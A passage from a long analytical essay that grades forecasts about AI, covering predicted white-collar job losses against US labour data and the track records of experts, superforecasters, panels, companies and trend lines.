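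People often exaggerate these forecasts when they repeat them. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, writes that Amodei predicted AI could eliminate all white-collar jobs, but he said it could eliminate half of the entry-level ones. The headline on Angelo's article changed Suleyman's "most" tasks to "all white-collar work".

Among those who expect less job loss, Assadi wrote "in order to get credit (or blame)" that there was less than a 30% chance of US unemployment exceeding 10% for any six-month span in the next five years. Since monthly records began in 1948, unemployment has stayed above 10% for six months only once, from September 1982 to June 1983, and about 7% of five-year periods include that spell. A probability just under 30% would be about four times that historical rate, but Assadi gave only an upper limit, so his real estimate may be far lower. His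 forecast also doesn't contradict Amodei's, because Amodei said only that such unemployment could happen, without giving a probability, and someone who put the chance at 25% would agree.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect many American workers to change occupations, but no net loss of jobs. They estimate that about 11 million may need to move to a different occupation over the next decade (6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt the technology). In 2023 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss, with 83 million jobs disappearing and 69 million appearing by 2027. In January 2025 it forecast a net gain, with 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030. Neither of the Forum's forecast periods has ended, but nobody will be able to check these forecasts, for the same reason nobody could check its earlier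 totals.

### How fast unemployment would have to rise

Amodei's unemployment figure is the easiest part of his forecast to track. If the latest rate is $u$ per cent and $m$ months remain, reaching 10% takes an average rise of

$$\frac{10-u}{m}$$

percentage points a month. The rate was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official data.

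| Starting from | Unemployment | Months to May 2030 | Monthly rise to reach 10% | Monthly rise to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 4.2% | 60 | 0.10 points | 0.26 points |
| June 2026 | 4.2% | 47 | 0.12 points | 0.34 points |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 42 | 0.14 points | 0.38 points |

A rise of 0.14 points a month would add about 240,000 people to the unemployed every month, taking the total from 6.9 million to about 17 million. Unemployment rose almost that fast between May 1979 and November 1982, also a 42-month period, when two recessions raised the rate from 5.6% to 10.8%. It rose faster in the financial crisis, from 4.4% in May 2007 to 10% in October 2009. A rate of 10% by May 2030 is therefore possible, but it would take something on the scale of the worst recessions since the Second World War. The monthly rate has never reached 20%, and its peak was 14.8% in April 2020.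 So far the rate has fallen, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later.

It is also unclear whether losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be enough to produce 10% unemployment. If there are 32 million white-collar jobs and a quarter of them are entry-level, half of the entry-level jobs would be 4 million. If everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, the rate would rise to about 6.4%. With the same entry-level share and nobody finding other work, reaching 10% would require a definition of "white-collar" that covers about 80 million jobs, roughly half of all American employment. Amodei may have had such a broad definition in mind, or he may have expected job losses well beyond the entry level.

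### Evidence that little has changed

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg reports that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. McCrory also compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs include fewer. If AI were replacing people, unemployment should have risen more in the first group, and it had not.

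His explanation was that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O\*NET database, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. He also found that users who knew more about their field succeeded more often with Claude and recovered better when it went wrong. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI".

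McCrory's comparison would miss unemployed graduates who have never had a job. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so these graduates count as neither exposed nor unexposed. The comparison would also miss people who have given up looking for work, because the surveys do not count them as unemployed.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab took a different approach in October 2025 and measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They used a dissimilarity index,

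$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}|,$$

where $s_{i,0}$ is occupation $i$'s share of all workers in the starting month and $s_{i,t}$ is its share $t$ months later. If office clerks fall from 10% to 8% of workers and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, $D$ is 2 points, meaning that 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread in the late 1990s, by about one point, and that some of the shift began before the release. They saw no sign of widespread disruption.

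The index covers the whole workforce, so a change in a small group barely affects it. If workers in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, losing a sixth of those jobs would move $D$ by about a third of a point.

### Evidence that young workers are losing out

The Stanford researchers found an effect in that small group. The November 2025 version of their study raised the estimated fall in employment relative to less exposed jobs from 13% to 16%, according to Tawil. Employment among older workers had not changed. Because the fall is relative, it doesn't mean that 16% of these jobs disappeared. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown by 5%, for example, the actual fall would be about 12%. Economists still dispute how much of the fall is due to AI.

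*AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 enter the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022, with no matching rise in layoffs. The newsletter is anonymous, but the figure matches one in a March 2026 study by McCrory and his Anthropic colleague Maxim Massenkoff, who found it only barely statistically significant. McCrory's research includes weak evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people and stronger evidence that unemployment has not risen.

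The largest estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gave 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers concluded companies had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

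They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it had barely changed. Amodei forecast a much larger drop, and in jobs rather than advertisements.

Some of those postings may have changed without disappearing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, describes research in which the consultancy PwC concluded that employers now ask more of applicants for entry-level jobs. A count of jobs would show no loss, even though a beginner who cannot get such a job is no better off than if it had vanished.

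### Why hiring can fall without raising unemployment

A company can shrink without laying anyone off. If 100 of its 1,000 staff retire or leave for other jobs each year and it replaces only 94 of them, it shrinks by 0.6% a year, roughly the rate at which American white-collar employment has fallen since April 2023. The people affected are the six each year who would otherwise have been hired.

The same thing can happen across a whole economy. Suppose that each month a fraction $s$ of people with jobs become unemployed, and a fraction $f$ of unemployed people find jobs. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, $s(1-u) = fu$, which gives

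$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}.$$

If the separation rate $s$ is 1% and the job-finding rate $f$ is 24%, unemployment is 4%. If employers then become more cautious and $f$ falls by a tenth to 21.6%, unemployment rises to only 4.4%. If layoffs also fall, so that $s$ drops by a tenth to 0.9%, unemployment returns to 4%. A market with little hiring and little firing can therefore have the same unemployment rate as a busy one, even though people with jobs are more secure and people looking for their first job have a harder time finding one.

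American employers announced 41% fewer job cuts between January and November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

New graduates are also too few to move the national unemployment rate much. About 2 million Americans earn a bachelor's degree each year. If an extra tenth of them could find no work, the rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. Many would instead take jobs that don't require a degree, which would not raise the rate.

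People who stop looking for work also hold the unemployment rate down. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%, and the share with a job fell from about 59.7% to 59.3%. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and 59.3% of adults had jobs, unemployment in November 2026 would have been 5.1%, not 4.0%.

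This doesn't show that AI drove these people out, because retirement in an ageing population and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the November report "awesomely strong" even though payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs when analysts expected a gain of 90,000. He argued that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so employers have nobody left to hire. But if employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising faster, and annual growth in hourly earnings instead slowed from 3.9% to 3.0% over the year, below inflation. That looks more like weak demand for workers, though it doesn't identify the cause.

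### What else could explain the missing jobs

The Burning Glass researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. As with entry-level software jobs, these causes are hard to separate from AI because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still cites interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to slow down.

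The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 explains the fall in white-collar jobs since 2023 better than it explains why they are now 4.5% below their 2005–2019 trend. If companies had only corrected for hiring too many people, employment should have returned to that trend. Companies may have overcorrected, or the trend may be the wrong comparison, because the labour force was growing in those years and is now shrinking. But a general shortage of workers cannot be the main reason office employment fell, since the rest of the economy still added 4.4 million workers.

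There are also more graduates competing for the same jobs. An earlier Burning Glass report, *No Country for Young Grads*, found that advertisements asking for less than three years' experience had fallen steeply since 2022 in exposed fields such as finance and project management. eWeek's *AI Takes on Entry-Level Work, Leaving Millions of College Grads Without Jobs* notes that the number of graduates was also surging. Even if openings had not changed, each graduate would have had a harder time finding work. Other Burning Glass research, discussed in Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026), found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees has shrunk. A slump in office work could explain this, but so could an oversupply of graduates.

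Comparing firms isolates the effect of AI better than a national trend does, because all firms face the same interest rates. Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. If those firms were typical of white-collar employers, AI could account for at most about two-thirds of the 4.5% shortfall, and possibly none of it. They may not be typical, since the study covered only AI programming tools and its data ended in March 2026.

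Automating tasks may also have had little effect on employment because most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together, as the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a book quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Slow adoption is a weaker explanation, since people have taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

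### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October and the most in any November since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). In the first eleven months of the year they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, up from about 55,000 in all of 2025.

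The cuts blamed on AI have grown strikingly, but they are small for an economy of this size. They make up about half of 1% of private employers' gross job losses, which run to 7 to 8 million a quarter. They average 13,000 a month. Even if everyone affected stayed unemployed, that would be about a twentieth of the monthly increase in unemployment needed to reach a 10% rate by May 2030.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. The firm counts announced plans, which companies may not carry out. A company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than a mistake. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported doubts that labour data supported the claims, along with advice that companies should name the work AI is changing. But some companies don't mention AI when it may have played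 a part. Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs in 2025 without citing it, as Angelo notes, while its chief executive wrote of reimagining the company's mission "for a new era". The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, where the Burning Glass researchers think most of the effect lies.

Earlier in 2026, the companies citing AI as a reason for job cuts were mostly technology firms such as Block, Snap and Atlassian. In November they were more often insurers and makers of consumer products, which tied the cuts to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, a forecast whose outcome the company can control.

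### How the forecasters changed their minds

Speaking online to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in May 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off", according to Mousicos. He was talking about AI's effect on employment, not its capabilities.

Suleyman's revision was less clear. In a podcast released on 8 June, four months after the *Financial Times* interview, he said he had expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles. His original forecast was about tasks rather than jobs, but helping someone complete a task is much weaker than fully automating it, so this was partly a retreat. It also brought him closer to his boss, Satya Nadella, who expects new and more demanding tasks to appear as AI takes over existing ones. The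 original forecast is still the one to score in August 2027.

Amodei's forecasts shifted back and forth. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May he sounded much more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and each person becomes about ten times as productive. In June he said that significant and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for government help such as wage insurance and a universal basic income. That same month, Mousicos counted him among the leaders who had backed away from predicting mass job losses.

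Amodei's positions in May and June are less contradictory than they look. Demand for software might keep up with a tenfold rise in output per person for a while, but few people want ten times as many tax returns. The 10% of the work left to people is also likely to require experience, such as deciding what to ask for and noticing when the answer is wrong. McCrory's finding that experts get more out of Claude is consistent with this. Experienced staff could become more valuable while employers find less for beginners to do, which would fit both Amodei's optimism in May 2026 and his original forecast about entry-level jobs.

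His deadline has moved as well. Tawil quotes him as saying that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs "in the next 1–5 years", and links this to the January 2026 essay. Counted from that essay, the deadline would be January 2031, eight months later than in the forecast he made to Axios. The original forecast should still be scored in May 2030, because restating the same range every year would postpone the deadline indefinitely.

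## Which forecasters did better

The records of forecasters who answered different questions are hard to compare. A banker who misjudged staff numbers may be as good a forecaster as an engineer who misjudged a test score. The best evidence comes from projects that put the same questions to several kinds of people at once.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

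Four of the outcomes concerned progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
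| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups thought each outcome was less likely than not. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84 (lower is better), while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology because they expected less change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected more change in AI than the superforecasters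 did, which made them less wrong in that field.

The two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both kinds of forecaster did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

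Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. A median cancels out errors in opposite directions, but not errors that most forecasters share, such as expecting too little from AI.

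Forecasting by extending a trend still requires choosing which years to use. For AI time horizons, METR's long-run average growth rate was too slow, but the pace of early 2025 would have been nearly right.

The tournament also tested whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions tended to hold a particular view of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good record on one-year questions is little help in judging who is right about the rest of the century.

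### The LEAP panel

The same institute now runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These groups gave very similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Economists and machine-learning experts also made almost identical forecasts in the METR trial of programmers, and both groups were wrong by about the same amount.

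The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who have forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario that resembles some of those claims. That figure should be read with care, because the question asked what the panel would say in 2030 about how fast progress had been. The institute changed how it reported the result after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

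Few of the panel's forecasts have come due, but the early results suggest that it was too cautious about capability. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey, about five years earlier than forecast. The miss looks smaller in absolute terms because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four leading models had already solved three between them.

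Something similar happened in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters for the longest task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

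Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts on every question. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Two forecasts each gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, but by very different dates.

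The first came from Aidan McLau, an AI developer, who wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models would probably solve one in 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. The second came from LEAP, whose *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to AIGazine.

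AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published an internal system's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check the next day.

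McLau was therefore about eight months too early. If a later OpenAI model counts, the forecast is rated "true later", with a delay ratio of about 1.5 to 1.7. The panel was far too late. A straight line between its figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2038, 13 years after the survey, but the event happened only one year after it. McLau's 60% has a Brier score of 0.36. The panel's 20% for 2030 scores 0.64, though its 60% for 2040 scores a respectable 0.16. McLau's forecast looked reckless and failed, but it was closer to the actual date than the considered view of several hundred experts. This is only one question, however, and the experts disagreed widely on it.

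In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished "grind", steady work whose length people can estimate, from insight, whose arrival people cannot predict. They also took the hypothesis's age as a hint that a proof was not close. A proof came 14 years later, from a system that had made part of mathematical insight more like grind.

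### Bold individuals and a sceptic

McLau's near miss was unusual among the forecasts that Taylor graded for 2025. Of the 12, one was right, one was partly right, and ten were false, mostly false or probably false. Nine of those ten expected too much from AI. An online commentator forecast a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which was not true. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models. Taylor warns that the sample leans towards optimists, as published forecasts generally do.

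The one forecast marked correct came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one of them.

Marcus's forecasts for 2024 are harder to grade. Marcus claimed to have got all seven right. A critic whom Marcus had asked to assess them gave a score of 3.25 out of seven, but accepted that four or even five would be defensible. They agreed that price wars had broken out and that nobody had a robust solution to AI systems making things up. They disagreed most about the forecast of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic thought that reasoning models, including o3 in December 2024, were a massive advance. Marcus replied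 that GPT-5 was the stated yardstick and that practically everyone had expected it soon.

Marcus has a point about the standard for judging predictions, since a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 within the year, and it arrived in August 2025. But the critic was right about progress. They again used different standards for "modest lasting corporate adoption": one counted companies that were trying AI, and the other counted only those that had put it to lasting use. Vague wording made the sceptic's prediction hard to prove wrong, much as it does for optimists' predictions.

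A second small collection gives a similar result to Taylor's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most publicized predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Hinton's on radiologists and Amodei's on code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

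### Yearly forecasts that their makers grade

The longest run of short-term AI forecasts comes from an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% if a partly right forecast counts as half.

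Whether 48% is good depends on how unlikely the events were. The authors say that most of their forecasts concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and that anyone could score well by always predicting that nothing would happen. That is reasonable, but the forecasts have no stated probabilities, so their skill can't be calculated from the record. They also grade themselves, though they publish their reasons and keep the original wording.

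Forecasts about what companies would do with AI were the most accurate, at 75% with half credit, and those about investment and geopolitics were the least accurate, at 38% each. The analysis covers editions up to 2024 and includes only four to ten forecasts in each of these categories.

The State of AI Report found that its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. This had happened by 2022, after the deadline. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which also happened late. In other cases it identified the right trend but named the wrong company.

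Consultancies rarely publish a full list of their graded predictions. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) reviews four hits and two misses that the firm picked from a larger set, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Some of the grading is also generous. Forrester had predicted that three-quarters of companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. As evidence, it cites a report that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI and adds that agent projects are probably similar, but the report didn't measure how often companies failed to build their own agent systems. Forrester's check on Starlink, the satellite internet service, was much better, because it compared a forecast of 6 million customers with the company's own count.

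### Crowds, markets and AI forecasters

Aggregate forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, though the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

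ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict events. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on it, including most of the people and most of the AI systems, scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

ForecastBench results also favor the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction over the statistician Nate Silver's. In 2025 Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Cowen expected one to two years (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). That summer Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with the ten best bots, and the professionals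 led by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points.

On that evidence, Cowen's forecast came true on time and Silver's came "true sooner than forecast". Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases and climate records, and that the leading systems may be combining market prices instead of forecasting independently. The first objection is stronger, because decision-makers often need forecasts about situations with little data. The second matters less here, because a system that matches people by using market prices has still matched them.

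### Experts and amateurs

A widely repeated finding, from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 analysis of 95 dated predictions, is that AI experts are no better than amateurs at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them. They found no support in the data for the idea that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

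Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rests on a mistake, which they acknowledge. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the spreadsheet Armstrong and Sotala used had no column for expertise. They had misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition and not on an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts.

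Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among researchers on artificial general intelligence, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group put it more than 75 years away. The data are sparse, and most of the predicted dates have not arrived, so these figures show which groups were more optimistic, not which were more accurate.

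Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts learn to judge well when they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. People forecasting human-level AI got no such feedback for decades, while forecasters of benchmark scores get it within a year. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023, made just after seeing how badly the 2022 forecasts had missed, were about right. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), concludes from case studies that experts are overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. The success of trend lines in the tournament fits that conclusion.

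### Why one spectacular success is weak evidence

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting something nobody else saw coming can be a sign of poor judgement, though people often trust forecasters who have done it. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while one who overreacts to every hint predicts them often and is occasionally right.

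Suppose inflation jumps in two quarters out of 40. A cautious forecaster never predicts a jump and is wrong twice. A bold forecaster predicts ten jumps and gets one right, making ten errors (nine false alarms and one missed jump). Anyone who remembers only the successful calls will rank the bold forecaster first, although the cautious one made a fifth as many errors.

Denrell and Fang supported the argument with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists gave the *Wall Street Journal*. In an interview reprinted as *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell says that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had by far the worst record overall.

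The newspaper data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, as a critic at Daily Speculations complains, so a few unusual quarters could have shaped the result. The result is also hard to apply to AI. Inflation and interest rates tended to return to normal in those years, so a forecaster who always expected a jump was usually wrong. AI benchmark scores rarely go back down, and large jumps have been common since 2022, so someone who repeatedly forecast rapid progress on benchmarks may have had a better model of the world and not just a habit of boldness.

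Judging a forecaster requires looking at all of their forecasts. The maths results of 2026 make Amodei's forecast of AI that matches Nobel prize winners look much less far-fetched, but the forecasts about code from the same talk were wrong for the industry as a whole. Success on one forecast should not lend much credibility to the others, particularly as they concern different steps towards automation.

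### Incentives and inside knowledge

Denrell and Fang used the newspaper's forecasts partly because the economists who made them had no reason to exaggerate. Denrell contrasts them with sports pundits, whose job is to attract viewers. Company heads who need to raise money and consultancies that want press coverage are in a similar position to the pundits. Sceptics with a public following can profit from being contrary. Participants in the tournament had incentives to be accurate, and they underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology.

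Being willing to bet money on a forecast doesn't always make it accurate either. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his own company would build an AI able to prove theorems as well as he could. Taylor also marked that prediction false.

AI companies don't always forecast too much, so incentives don't fully explain their forecasts. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. An OpenAI system settled a 90-year-old question about fluids in September 2026, so the second prediction came "true sooner than forecast".

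Insiders see new models first, which seems to help them predict what those models will soon do. Schrittwieser, at Anthropic, was right about day-long tasks, for example. But insiders can also underestimate their own models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining prize problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher there, but the Navier-Stokes proof took about 88 hours.

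Inside knowledge helps even less in predicting what happens outside the laboratory. Amodei could see how much code Claude wrote at Anthropic, but not how fast other companies would change. The forecasts of LEAP's industry experts did not differ systematically from those of its academics.

### A count of the verdicts so far

The table counts the 36 settled forecasts that have received a verdict so far. It leaves out forecasts that are still open, cannot be scored, or have been graded only by Taylor or another outsider. Where a forecast could be read in several ways, the count uses the broadest reading, so Amodei's 90% covers the whole industry, Hinton's forecast covers scans of every kind, and Forrester's 6% is a net loss of jobs.

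| Type of forecaster | Settled | True on time | True sooner | True later | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology companies and their heads | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI researchers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Economists and the 1966 commission | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bankers, consultancies and the World Economic Forum | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Published sceptics (Marcus) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
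| Surveys, panels and contests | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Trend lines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other commentators | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 16 |

These forecasts are a sample, and several come from the same person, so they don't give a success rate for any group, but they do show which way each group tended to err. Companies, bankers and consultancies mostly predicted too much too soon, while panels and the trend line mostly predicted too little. Seven of the ten forecasts by AI researchers were too early, and all seven date from 2016 or before. The other three, made since 2025 and all about time horizons, were on time or too cautious.

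The groups also forecast different things. Five of the seven forecasts by bankers, consultancies and the Forum were about the number of jobs, while four of the five from surveys, panels and contests were about what AI would be able to do. Some of the difference between the rows therefore comes from the questions rather than the forecasters.

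## Which kinds of question were forecast better

Forecasts of nearly the same event can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. The best evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### Every task or every occupation

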